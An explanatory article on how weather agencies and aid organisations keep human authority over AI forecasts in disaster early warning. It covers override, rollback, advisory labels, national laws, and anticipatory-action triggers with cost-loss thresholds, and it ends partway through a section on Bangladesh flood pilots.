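# Human override and rollback of AI forecasts in disaster early warning

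## How a warning is made and where AI forecasts enter

An early warning system is the people, instruments and procedures a country uses to detect a coming storm, flood or other hazard and warn those in its path in time for them to act. These systems depend on forecasts. Since 2025, several large weather agencies have added AI forecast models to the physics-based models they already ran. The AI models learn from past weather or river data how one state of the atmosphere or river follows another. Forecasters call any model output they consult "guidance". It has no official force, and people still issue the official forecast and the warning. They exercise this authority through two procedures, override and rollback. In an override, a person decides to depart from what the models, or a trigger agreed in advance, would have produced, and records that decision. In a rollback, an agency takes an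 AI model, or one version of it, out of the forecast process and returns to other guidance that it has named beforehand.

The *Warning Value Chain Glossary* divides a complete warning system into four parts: knowledge of who and what is at risk, monitoring and forecasting, warnings from an official source, and preparedness to respond. If one part fails, the whole system can fail, as when a flood forecast is accurate but nobody in the town hears the siren.

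### From the river gauge to the evacuation

In this example, where all figures are invented, a river town has an embankment that holds back water up to 5.0 metres on the town gauge. At 06:00 on Monday, the gauge reads 2.8 metres and heavy rain is heading for the hills upstream. Any flood will peak at about 06:00 on Wednesday.

A warning starts with measurements from river gauges, rain gauges, radar, satellites and aircraft. People chose where to put the instruments years earlier, so there is little left to decide on the day. Because the instruments leave gaps, software combines their measurements with an earlier short-range forecast to estimate the complete current state of the atmosphere. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation and its result the analysis. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, gives the traditional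 order as observations, data assimilation, physics-based forecast. He works at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that computes global forecasts for its member states.

Several models now use the analysis as the starting point for their forecasts. An AI model forecasts 90 mm of rain on the hills by Wednesday, and a physics-based model forecasts 65 mm. A river model uses these amounts to predict peak levels of 5.4 and 4.6 metres at the town gauge. The agency's scientists chose these models months ago, but no one has yet made any decisions about this flood.

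The duty forecaster is the first to do so, and has a deadline. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) begins one of its forecast cycles at 12:00 UTC and releases the official forecast at 15:00, but the 12:00 run of the main American physics-based model does not arrive until about 16:00. Forecasters therefore use the 06:00 run, shifted so that its storm matches the real one at 12:00, according to the NHC's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*. They also have to keep each forecast consistent with the last. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), NHC director Michael Brennan says continuity is a large part of what a human forecaster provides, because single models can change drastically between updates.

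In the river town, the forecaster settles on a peak of 4.8 metres, with about a one in three chance that the water passes 5.0 metres. The flood service publishes this as its official forecast. The authorised service decides separately whether that chance is large enough to warn people to act. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and water, says in *Artificial intelligence* that national services must remain the authoritative source of public warnings. In *Forecasting the Future*, Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) are more guarded about the long run. They say that some routine forecasts might become fully automatic, but that those affecting life and property will "probably" stay under human scrutiny.

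*Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems* (2022) places responsibility for spreading the warning and responding to it with government and local decision-makers. In the town, this means that the mayor and the civil protection office, rather than the flood service, put up flood barriers along the quay and move the residents of a riverside care home to higher ground.

### Learned models and physics-based models

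A physics-based model solves equations of motion, heat and moisture step by step on a supercomputer. An AI model starts from the same kind of analysis but applies relationships learned from decades of past weather, and it runs much faster. Wallace Hogsett draws this contrast in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

*AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the global AI model of the German weather service (Deutscher Wetterdienst, DWD) works. The model uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state three hours ago to predict the state three hours ahead. It then uses this prediction as the current state and repeats the step, so a two-day forecast takes 16 steps.

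During training, the developers tune the model to minimise the average squared gap between its predictions and the past record, giving some variables and heights more weight than others. Suppose a thunderstorm is equally likely to drop 40 mm of rain on the town or none, and the data don't indicate which. A forecast of 40 mm has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1,600 the other half, an average of 800. A forecast of 20 mm has a squared error of 400 every time. Training therefore favours 20 mm, even though that amount will not fall in either case.

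AICON's behavior is broadly consistent with this arithmetic. Göcke and colleagues measured less small-scale variation in its wind fields than in those of ICON, DWD's physics-based model. DWD's forecasters, who compared the two models almost daily during a trial period, noticed that AICON tended to under-predict strong winds and other extremes. Their impressions are not backed by scores, but they agree with the measurements. For Typhoon Sinlaku in April 2026, ICON predicted a storm weaker than the real one, and AICON predicted an even weaker storm than ICON did.

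Developers can change the training target, though. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) announced a replacement for the point-by-point squared error in the main American AI model. The agency expects this change, together with further training, to reduce blurring at longer range and improve forecasts of hurricane strength.

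Rain matters most to the river town, and the German results for rain are mixed. In the summer of 2025, AICON was better than ICON at predicting where 24-hour rainfall would exceed a given amount one and two days ahead. But compared with satellite estimates for the same months, it forecast too little rain over most land areas. Beyond about three days, it also produces unrealistically heavy rain at the same isolated points along coasts. Forecasters who have seen this fault before will discount such rain immediately, which is one reason agencies give staff months with a new model before relying on it.

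AI and physics-based models calculate forecasts differently, so they make different kinds of error. Hogsett counts this as a gain, since the differences help forecasters see the full range of what might happen. But the models also share data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. AICON starts from ICON's analysis, so if the satellites missed a plume of moist air, both models begin without it. AICON also learned from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that DWD made by combining old observations with ICON. Göcke and colleagues found that this reanalysis was already smoother than DWD's operational analyses, and that AICON seems to amplify the smoothing. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that ECMWF's AI ensemble was likewise trained on decades of reanalysis and eight years of analyses from the centre's physics-based system. Pinnington describes work at ECMWF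 on models that forecast directly from observations, which would remove the shared analysis.

WMO adds that AI models may perform worse where observations are sparse, during rare events and in conditions unlike their training data. Most floods that call for a warning are rare events.

### Ensembles, lead time and the cost of being wrong

A single model run gives one number and no indication of how far to trust it. Forecasters therefore use an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same period made from slightly different starting states or model versions. The AI ensemble that ECMWF (2025) brought into operation has 51 members. Running the rain forecast from each member through the town's river model gives 51 possible peak river levels. If 17 of them pass 5.0 metres, the raw chance of a flood over the embankment is one in three, which is where Monday's figure came from.

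AI models run so quickly that forecasters can easily add members to an ensemble. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can generate 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone. A larger ensemble shows the range of a model's forecasts in more detail, but it doesn't correct an error that all the members share.

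Lead time is the period between the issue of a warning and the expected onset of the hazard. Modellers also use the term for how far ahead a forecast extends. The town's forecast on Monday at 06:00 predicted the hazard 48 hours ahead, but the service weighed the evidence for half a day and warned at 18:00, which left a lead time of 36 hours. If the barriers take 12 hours to put up and the care home takes 20 hours to empty, the mayor can wait until Tuesday at 10:00 at the latest. Waiting would allow the mayor to use newer and usually better forecasts, which will arrive on Monday night and Tuesday morning. More accurate models make this trade-off easier. The Straits Times reports a DeepMind paper in which three-day cyclone forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

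A false alarm is a warning for a flood that does not come, and a miss is a flood that comes without a warning. Suppose the barriers and the move cost €100,000, and a flood does €2 million more damage to an unprepared town than to a prepared one. A false alarm then costs €100,000, and a miss costs €1.9 million after subtracting what the town saved by not preparing. On average, acting saves money whenever the chance of a flood exceeds €100,000 divided by €2 million, which is 5 percent. One chance in three is well above that, so the service warns even though its best estimate, 4.8 metres, is below the top of the embankment.

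By the same sum, a town that acted each time the chance stood at exactly 5 percent would prepare for a disaster that didn't come 19 times out of 20, and would still break even over the years. Many residents would call such a system broken, and some might stop listening to its warnings. The sum leaves that out, along with deaths and injuries, which the glossary lists among the things whose monetary value is not agreed. So neither kind of model can determine the right balance between misses and false alarms.

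### AI models in operational use in late 2026

ECMWF runs its AI system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. The single forecast became operational in February 2025 and the ensemble in July 2025. ECMWF put version 2 of both into service on 12 May 2026, the same day it upgraded the physics-based system, and stopped running the AI models built by outside developers (ECMWF, 2026).

DWD has used AICON fully operationally since 2 March 2026, and German weather warnings are now based partly on its output. In the United States, NOAA, the parent agency of the National Weather Service, runs a single AI forecast, an AI ensemble and a hybrid ensemble that combines AI and physics-based members.

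The NHC's operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP in the Straits Times report that the centre began using AI models in operations in late June 2025. In 2026 it added the DeepMind model to some of its consensus aids, which average several models to give forecasters a starting point for the official forecast. On the NHC's model page, updated on 1 June 2026, the DeepMind model is one of six members of a plain average for storm tracks. If it places a hurricane 120 km east of a point on which the other five agree, the average moves 20 km east. The aid needs only two members to run, and with two the shift would be 60 km. An AI forecast can therefore move the forecaster's starting point before anyone has looked at that forecast separately.

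River forecasting appears to be at an earlier stage in its use of AI. WMO and Google have piloted AI flood forecasting with the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam. In May 2026, WMO began a five-year flood project, supported by South Korea, that will explore AI among other methods. So in a town like the one above, AI is more likely to have produced the rain forecast than the river-level forecast.

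### Forecast, warning and action

On Tuesday at 08:00 the forecaster concludes that the AI model's forecast of 90 mm was wrong. She can set that run aside and work from the physics-based one. This takes minutes, and nobody outside the office notices. If the fault keeps recurring, the agency can roll the model back altogether.

The warning is harder to undo because it has already gone out to thousands of phones and in radio bulletins. The service has to send a second message to everyone who received the first, and some people will get only one of the two.

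The mayor decides what action to take. She can stop the barrier crew halfway and bring the care home's residents back, but the overtime money is already spent, and frail people have made two unnecessary journeys.

None of these reversals automatically causes the next. If a forecaster drops an AI run, the warning stays in force until the service cancels it, and cancelling it does not by itself bring evacuees back. The mayor may halt the evacuation while the warning stands, or continue it after the service withdraws the warning if she thinks the river is more dangerous than the forecast indicates.

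Forecasters can also correct a forecast upward, and they will sometimes need to if a model tends to under-predict extremes. If both models had shown a harmless 4.0 metres on Monday, and the forecaster had seen only at 14:00 on Tuesday that they were too low, she could have raised the forecast at once and the service could have issued a warning within the hour. But the care home would still have needed 20 hours, and only 16 would have been left before the peak.

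## What advisory status means

In the river town, the flood service forecast a peak of 4.8 metres although the AI model's rain implied 5.4. An agency that works this way will usually call its AI output advisory, meaning that the output informs a human decision and cannot issue a warning itself. (Hurricane centres also call their regular bulletins advisories, which is an unrelated use of the word.)

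Calling AI output "advisory" can be a legal, procedural or factual claim. The output is legally advisory if only an authorised agency may issue the warning. It is procedurally advisory if a person has to approve the forecast before it goes out. It is factually advisory if that person could have decided differently, and would have if the other evidence had contradicted the forecast.

A forecaster can have formal authority over a warning without being able to judge the AI forecast behind it. Suppose the flood service gives one duty forecaster 40 towns to cover and four minutes for each. For every town she sees the AI model's peak level and a button marked "approve", but no second model. By law, only the service can issue the warning, and the record shows that she approved the forecast. But she would have approved it even if it had been wrong by a metre. A statute can settle who issues warnings,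 a workflow can make approval compulsory, and a label such as "guidance" can remind everyone of both, but none of these gives her the time, the second source or the knowledge of the model's faults that she would need to disagree.

### Who may warn the public

In October 2025, WMO's members approved new technical regulations on early warning services at an extraordinary session of the World Meteorological Congress, their governing assembly. According to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025), one purpose is to have countries write the authoritative role of their national weather and water services into law. The Congress also adopted a call for cooperation on AI. When WMO published the call that November, it stressed the "single official and authoritative voice" of those services (WMO, 2025).

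Both announcements add that AI must complement, not replace, existing forecasting methods and infrastructure. This protects physics-based models, instruments and data networks, but it doesn't guarantee human control, because a country could keep all of those and still let software send the warnings. The Congress's resolution on bringing AI into WMO's network of forecasting centres also recognises that AI has considerable difficulties with local high-impact weather and with rivers, and calls for testing before operational use.

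WMO officials have since repeated the principle, for example at a Brussels workshop described in WMO's *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems* (2026). But a country needs its own law to stop anyone else from issuing warnings.

Article 22 of China's Meteorological Law reserves public forecasts and severe weather warnings for official stations, and companies may only pass these on. China has since added rules for AI, in a joint regulation that its weather service and internet regulator issued on 23 April 2025 and that took effect on 1 June. The China Meteorological Administration's *Measures for AI Meteorological Application Services of China promulgated* (2025) describes the regulation as the first legal standard of its kind among WMO members. *AI + Meteorology* (Pan, 2025), a presentation by an official of the administration, lists the duties. A company that offers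 AI weather services must register with the provincial weather authority, file its algorithm, undergo a security assessment and label AI-generated products. The requirements are stricter for disaster forecasting than for a tourist weather app. A company that meets them still may not issue its own warnings to the public.

The law became an issue in July 2026, when Typhoon Bavi approached eastern China and self-described weather enthusiasts used open-source AI models to post their own forecasts. One blogger in Shandong province gave a "90 per cent chance" that Bavi would move deep into the province, Peng (2026) reported in *Chinese bloggers warned AI storm forecasts may be illegal*. Others sold forecasts for single locations at about 10 yuan each. Many of the videos carried a small disclaimer in one corner: personal opinion, for reference only. In the view of Li Lei, a law scholar, anyone may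 analyse weather data, but an individual who publishes a forecast breaks Article 22, even with such a disclaimer. He was quoted in *博主自行发布台风预测还收费？* (2026), a version of a state radio report published by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经.

*网络博主发布AI台风预报，涉嫌违法* (2026), a report by the state radio channel 中国之声, gives the maximum fine as 50,000 yuan. It also quotes Huang Xiang, who teaches law and emergency management in Nanjing, as saying that a forecast addresses the public at large, while a weather service addresses an individual customer. These are two scholars' readings, not a court's, and Huang's is hard to apply to the 10-yuan forecasts, since each went to a single buyer. The report also gives a practical reason for caution. Guo Shan, who works on the Chinese AI model Fuxi, said that such models produce one value about every 25 km and capture extreme rain and wind poorly.

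Hong Kong is more permissive than the mainland. Its Observatory lets anyone browse the output of conventional and AI models on a public web page. In the newspaper column *民间「风暴预测」满天飞 内地规范资讯发放 香港可参考？*, 聂风 (2026) asked whether the city should copy the mainland's ban. Leung Wing-mo, a former assistant director of the Observatory, thought it should not, and expects residents to check what they read and treat baseless storm stories as a joke. The chair of the legislature's environmental affairs panel also saw no need for a law, but wanted the government to promote official messages more actively. Hong Kong residents therefore have to sort official forecasts from the rest as a storm approaches, whereas the mainland's ban gives people one forecast to follow.

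### Rules written for AI in general

The United States has no rule of this kind among the measures described here, but it does have one for AI across the federal government. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it as memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which requires agencies to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact AI". A legal summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, defines this as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on, among other things, human health or public safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, train the people who oversee it, provide safeguards for human intervention, and pause the system if it doesn't comply.

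A hurricane warning affects public safety, so whether the rule covers a forecast model depends on whether the model is "a principal basis" for the warning. NOAA could argue that a model is not one if it is averaged with five others and a forecaster then adjusts the average using aircraft measurements. That argument would be weaker if forecasters rarely departed from the model. It is also weaker because the definition says "a" principal basis rather than "the", so several models might qualify at once. A model's legal position under this rule may therefore depend on whether it is advisory in practice.

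The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and a summary by the software firm INNOQ includes neither weather forecasts nor public hazard warnings among them. Two entries cover related uses. One covers AI used in managing critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, but only when the AI serves as a safety component, according to the Austrian regulator RTR. The other covers AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending out police, firefighters and medical aid, according to *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, an article by the vendor RAYVN that quotes the text. A flood forecast would therefore probably not count as high-risk, although software that decided where to send ambulances first during the flood would.

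Official examples leave some borderline cases unclear. The European Commission's help desk for the Act reasons that a system that can detect but not intervene lacks a safety function. It also excludes software that forecasts electricity demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions. Yet the Commission includes a system that spots anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns. By analogy, a river model that only informs the flood service looks exempt, but the same model might be in scope if a water company used it to decide when to open its sluices.

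Nobody has to settle this soon, because the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's commentary on the Commission's draft classification guidelines. For now, the clearest contrast is with China, which puts disaster forecasting in its strictest tier.

### The wording of labels, and who reads it

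The terms for advisory output differ with the reader. The American forecasters in the previous section know model output as "guidance", which professionals understand to mean that the decision is still open. In the newsletter of Taiwan's national disaster-reduction centre, *人工智慧技術在氣象災害預警的應用* (王, 林 and colleagues, 2025) uses similar language. It calls the centre's AI output "display products" and describes its ensemble of typhoon tracks as a reference for judging where a storm will go.

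To decide whether to trust an AI forecast, a forecaster needs to know which model produced it and which analysis the model started from. The term "AI reference" does not identify either, so it can cover forecasts of very different quality. In one account of Typhoon Danas in 2025, Google DeepMind's AI model GraphCast predicted the track comparatively well when it started from ECMWF's analysis, but its track was far off when it started from the American analysis.

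Members of the public need to know whether the weather service endorses the forecast they are reading. The label that China requires on AI-generated products shows how a forecast was made, but not whether the service endorses it. The disclaimer "Personal opinion, for reference only" comes closer to making that clear, but the bloggers put it in a corner of the screen while speaking with great confidence.

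"Operational" can also mislead. When DWD calls AICON operational, it means that the agency runs the model around the clock, supports it and uses it in forecasting, but people still issue the warnings. DWD also publishes AICON's output on its open-data server for anyone to download. If an app developer turned those files into a map, users could easily mistake guidance from an official source for an official forecast.

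### How AICON entered operations

On 2 September 2025, DWD began running AICON 24 hours a day, monitored by the agency's operators but without full operational status. For the next six months, forecasters compared it almost daily with ICON and other physics-based and AI models. Göcke and colleagues write that this period was meant to let forecasters learn the model's properties and build trust in it while developers collected their feedback. DWD declared the model fully operational on 2 March 2026, after the forecasters' assessments and a separate comparison with measurements had both shown it to be useful.

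AICON had smaller errors than ICON for most surface variables in the first few days, and the difference was clearer in summer than in winter. Its errors for surface pressure were larger than ICON's beyond about the second day.

The forecasters concentrated on Germany and Central Europe, on forecasts up to three days ahead, and on rain, temperature, wind and pressure. Overall, they judged AICON's quality to be very similar to ICON's. They rated its rain forecasts as equally good in position and amount. It did better with rain along weather fronts than with showers and thunderstorms, and it sometimes overestimated the effect of hills and mountains. In a few of the more extreme cases it underestimated peak rainfall, as did the other models.

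These verdicts came without scores, and Göcke and colleagues do not say how many cases the forecasters examined, how often they disagreed with one another, or what result would have kept the model out of use. These gaps matter when a forecaster has to decide whether to issue a warning. Suppose she must warn of severe gusts once they reach 105 km/h, and AICON predicts 95 (both figures are invented). She knows from the trial that the model tends to underpredict strong winds, but not by how much. If its forecasts are typically 5 km/h too low, she can leave the warning off; if they are 15 km/h too low, she should issue it.

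The trial's focus also left gaps. AICON starts to produce false rain along coasts at about the lead time where the forecasters' main attention stopped. Tropical cyclones were outside their region. Typhoon Sinlaku formed in the western Pacific about five weeks after the model became operational. AICON's track was better than ICON's in the forecasts of 9 and 10 April, but AICON lost this advantage over the next two days as the typhoon rapidly strengthened. In the forecast of 12 April, its track ran partly outside the range of ICON's ensemble. German forecasters may never need to warn anyone about a typhoon, but AICON is a global model and anyone can use its data.

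Trust can also grow for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. Göcke and colleagues used a "flip-flop index" to measure how much each model's forecasts moved back and forth between runs. Suppose four successive forecasts of Wednesday's wind are 14, 17, 15 and 19 metres per second, and the true value is 20. The third forecast moved 2 away from the truth, so the index is 2. If the forecasts had been 14, 15, 17 and 19, it would have been 0. AICON scored significantly lower than ICON for every variable tested in April 2026, and Göcke and colleagues suggest that forecasters may find steadier forecasts more trustworthy. But a model that predicted 14 every time would also score 0, so a forecaster who trusts AICON because its forecasts rarely jump could end up trusting it most when they are consistently too low.

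China's weather service is taking a more formal approach. In April 2026 it launched a second demonstration programme in which AI models compete under a standardised evaluation before moving from research into operations, according to WMO's *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched* (2026). Common scores would make it easier to compare models and to explain why one was rejected. But they would not give forecasters the months of daily use that DWD's staff had, and a service would benefit from both.

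### When the AI forecast is already in the starting point

The NHC's decision to add the DeepMind model to some of its track and intensity consensus aids in 2026 changed nothing legally or procedurally. Its specialists still write the official forecast. In the report carried by The Straits Times, Dan Brown of the NHC says that specialists use experience to choose among the models and blend them, and that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Specialists' experience and their own analysis of those data give them good grounds for disagreeing with any single model.

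It is harder to tell whether an AI forecast is advisory in practice when it is part of an average. In the earlier example of a six-model average, the DeepMind model moved the starting point 20 km east. Suppose the specialist distrusts that shift and puts the official track 10 km west of the average. She has formally overruled the aid, but her forecast is still 10 km east of the point on which the other five models agreed, solely because the AI model was included.

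The specialist may be right to leave her starting point there. Brown counts the DeepMind model among the best track and intensity aids, and ignoring a good model to prove her independence would help nobody. But she needs to see how the AI members affect her starting point. A plain average is quick to recalculate, so a centre could display each aid with and without them. The display would matter more for a weighted average. If the AI model had 40 percent of the weight, the same 120 km disagreement would move the starting point 48 km.

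### When no forecaster stands in between

Some AI forecasts reach people without a forecaster reviewing them. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (Ndlovu, 2026) describes a service that a private laboratory in Cape Town says it deployed across South Africa in February 2026. An AI model from the chip maker NVIDIA computes a global forecast every six hours. People ask questions on WhatsApp, and a language model uses the forecast to write a conversational reply. The design also includes severe weather alerts for users who sign up.

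In the paper's sample exchange, a user asks whether it is safe to visit Kruger National Park the following week. The reply advises against it because the flood risk is high from Tuesday to Thursday, and suggests waiting until Friday and watching the park's alerts. It gives the forecast's age as about six hours but does not say that the advice comes from a source other than the national weather service. The forecast, warning and recommended action come in one friendly message that no person has approved. Huang's distinction between the public and the individual customer would be hard to apply here, because each reply goes to one person but all the replies use the same forecast.

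In January 2026 the South African Weather Service issued its highest alert before deadly floods, yet evacuations in the Kruger park began only after the flooding had started. Ndlovu concludes that communication failed rather than prediction, and that people are more likely to act on a message that sounds like a knowledgeable friend. This is a serious argument for the WhatsApp service, but if the official forecast was accurate and too few people acted on it, the same channel could have carried the official warning. The paper reports performance figures for speed and cost, but for accuracy it relies on published results for AI models and does not check them against South African weather. Ndlovu says that the service should complement the national agency, and that setting the balance between false alarms and misses requires partnership with local authorities.

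In 2025, India's agriculture ministry led a project that texted about 38 million farmers the chances that the monsoon rains would begin in their area, so that they could decide when to plant. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested the candidate models on past seasons, including years from 1965 to 1978 that were not in the models' training data. For 2019 to 2024, in India's core monsoon region, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead predicted the start of the rains with an error around two days smaller than that of a forecast based on the historical average date. However, the probabilities the models gave were too high. The project blended two of the models, ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, and corrected the probabilities before sending them.

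That season was hard to forecast because the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled. In forecasts started on 20 May, both models predicted the early rain and the dry spell of almost three weeks that followed across much of central India. A farmer there who planted on news of the rain in the south could have lost the seed.

A government ministry backed these messages, unlike the bloggers' forecasts and the WhatsApp replies. Masiwal and colleagues describe human judgement that came mostly before the season, when people defined what counted as the start of the rains, chose the models and decided how to correct them. After that the calculation could run, and with 38 million recipients, nobody could have weighed each message separately. Whatever control people had over an individual text therefore depended on how well they had made those earlier choices.

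## Triggers and actions agreed and signed in advance

Like the planners of the Indian monsoon project, aid agencies can make their main choices in advance, an approach they call anticipatory action. Months before a flood season, they agree which forecast will be bad enough to act on, what they will do when that forecast is issued and who will pay.

Anticipatory action has three parts, which Amuron and Smith, in *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action*, call the trigger, the early action and the financing. The trigger is a forecast or measured value, fixed in advance, at which the agreed actions begin. Red Cross and Red Crescent societies write all three into an Early Action Protocol, and the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) writes them into a framework. Both are playbooks, signed documents that fix the triggers, actions, money and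 people responsible before the event.

Money most clearly separates a playbook from an ordinary emergency plan. *From Pilot to Policy* (Katch, 2026) reports that strict audit rules in the Philippines used to make it difficult for local authorities to spend disaster funds before a storm arrived, and part of the budget went unused. A law passed in 2025 now lets the authorities release funds before a severe storm strikes.

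According to the Anticipation Hub's *Triggers*, some organisations bind themselves to fixed thresholds, others rely on expert judgement, and some combine the two. The definition of anticipatory action in ReliefWeb's *Guidance* (2025) allows for these differences by requiring either thresholds or "decision-making rules" agreed beforehand.

### A framework that uses an AI flood forecast

OCHA coordinates a framework for floods on the Benue River in Adamawa State, north-eastern Nigeria, which took effect in July 2025. According to the Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025), the framework draws on the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) and Google's Flood Hub. GloFAS turns ECMWF's weather forecasts into forecasts of river flow, while Flood Hub provides river forecasts from Google's AI model.

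UN agencies drew up and endorsed the framework together with the Nigerian vice president's office, the humanitarian ministry and the national agencies for emergencies, rivers and weather. Two UN-managed funds set aside $7 million: $5 million from the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) and $2 million from the Nigeria Humanitarian Fund.

On 8 September 2025 the river forecast passed the agreed threshold when GloFAS predicted a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki within five days, according to the World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (WFP, 2025). Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the flood forecasts, and the funds then released the money. The Anticipation Hub (2025) dates the crossing to 7 September. It describes the agencies' confirmation but does not say what would have happened if they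 had disagreed with the forecast.

WFP cites only the GloFAS forecast as grounds for the decision. Neither WFP nor the Anticipation Hub gives a threshold for Google's model or explains how the two sources combine. The AI forecast could trigger the release of $7 million on its own if either source is enough, but could only block the release if both have to agree.

The lead time is also unclear. WFP reports that the framework calls for a trigger 14 to 20 days before the expected flood, yet the forecast WFP cites had a lead time of five days. Five days is enough to send cash to people already on a list, but it leaves little time to buy and move shelter materials.

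Within 72 hours, WFP had sent cash to about 83,500 people according to the Anticipation Hub, or 73,370 according to WFP's own sheet. Each household received about $135, enough to cover the basic needs of six people. Other agencies vaccinated and dewormed more than 288,000 animals, and warning messages reached over 400,000 people.

The flood then came as predicted, according to ReliefWeb's *Nigeria*, a summary of a workshop held that November. One correct activation is not enough to establish how often the trigger would fire without a flood following. It also provides little evidence about places outside the plan, which covered four local government areas while floods hit 112 across the region (WFP, 2025). Workshop participants asked for an early review of the framework and for several layers of triggers. None of these accounts mentions a stop rule, a condition under which the agencies would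 halt actions already begun.

A year earlier in the same state, the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, had used data from Google's flood model in the trigger for cash payments to 3,000 households, according to Google's *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments*. Google reports that the cash arrived at least five to seven days before the flood peak. This is the company's account of its own product, and it doesn't show what other sources the trigger used or how much weight each had.

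### Deriving the start threshold

The sum that gave the river town its 5 percent has a general form, known as the cost-loss rule. Suppose acting costs C and, if a flood comes, prevents damage of L, the avoidable loss. With a flood chance of p, acting pays when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

Suppose early action costs €20,000 and would prevent €100,000 in losses if a flood came. The agency should act when the chance of a flood is above 20 percent. If 14 of an ensemble's 50 members predict a flood, the raw chance is 28 percent, so the agency acts.

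The rule assumes that the ensemble's 28 percent is a true probability, but the raw share of ensemble members often is not. It also assumes that the action works and that the agency must decide now or never. If the agency could wait for a better forecast, that option would have a value the rule leaves out. The rule also weighs every euro equally, although a family that loses its only cow suffers more than the cow's market price reflects. Counting that suffering would raise L and lower the threshold.

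Cash payments also weaken the assumption that money spent on a false alarm is wasted. If no flood comes, a poor household that received $135 still has the money, whereas a concrete barrier has been of no use. The cost of a false alarm is then the expense of delivering the cash, plus whatever good the money would have done elsewhere. Agencies could therefore justify giving cash at a lower chance of flooding than they would need for building barriers.

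Actual thresholds are often much higher than 20 percent. In Nepal, one of the conditions for releasing most of the money is a 70 percent chance, in the three-day GloFAS forecast, that the river will pass its 1-in-2-year flow, which it exceeds in about half of all years. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Triggering anticipatory action for floods in Nepal* describes how OCHA's data team set the trigger by identifying past floods from river gauges and checking how well earlier forecasts had predicted them.

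Taken literally, the cost-loss rule would justify a 70 percent threshold only if acting cost 70 percent of the avoidable loss. But a fund with limited money has a good reason to wait for stronger evidence. Suppose the agency could expect to prevent a loss of 50 by keeping the 20 in the example for later in the season. Spending it now gives up that 50, so the threshold rises to 50 percent. A flow that returns every second year may also do little damage, so a 70 percent chance of that flow may mean a much smaller chance of disaster.

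L is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can observe the same village going through the same flood with and without help. Slides published by the Financial Protection Forum (2025) describe a trial in Bangladesh designed to estimate it more closely. The trial randomly assigns 300 villages along the Jamuna River to three equal groups. One group gets help before the flood, another gets fast help afterwards, and the third gets help later still.

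### Why the stop threshold is lower

Suppose the agency has spent 8 of its 20 when the next forecast arrives, and only 8 of the 50 members, or 16 percent, now predict a flood. The agency should continue, even though 16 percent is below the start threshold. It can't recover the 8 it has already spent. Finishing the work costs another 12 and still prevents a loss of 100 if the flood comes, so continuing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 12 percent. Once only 5 remains to be spent, the agency should stop only if the chance falls below 5 percent.

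This holds when half-finished work protects nobody and the agency can't recover any of the money. If it could return supplies worth 3, continuing would in effect cost 15, and the stop threshold would be 15 percent. If the first 8 had already prevented 40 of the 100, the remaining 12 would prevent only 60 more, so the stop threshold would be 12 divided by 60, or 20 percent, the same as the start threshold. An agency that does its most useful work first therefore has less reason to continue when the forecast risk falls.

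The Cameroon Red Cross's flood protocol includes a stop rule. One person monitors the trigger and alerts suppliers when the river forecast reaches a preliminary threshold. If it reaches the full threshold, the society's secretary general requests the money, and staff have nine days to act. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) says a "shutdown mechanism" applies if the activation conditions subside. Applied literally, this rule would end the work as soon as the forecast dropped below the start threshold. In the example, the agency would stop at 16 percent, saving 12 but giving up protection worth 16 on average.

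In Djibouti, a flood forecast reached the Red Crescent's trigger on 14 November 2023. The society carried out its early actions from 16 to 23 November, but the predicted flood never came. The IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) gives the dates but not the later forecasts, so readers cannot judge whether a stop rule would have saved anything.

### One river, two playbooks

Releasing the money in two stages also limits the cost of a false alarm. The UN's 2020 pilot for the Jamuna began with a readiness trigger. According to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh*, this trigger required a forecast, made ten days ahead, of a more than 50 percent chance that the flow at the Bahadurabad gauge would pass 100,000 cubic metres per second over three days. The designers used GloFAS for this stage because it was the only openly available model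 that could forecast ten days ahead and show the flow staying high for three days in a row, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*.

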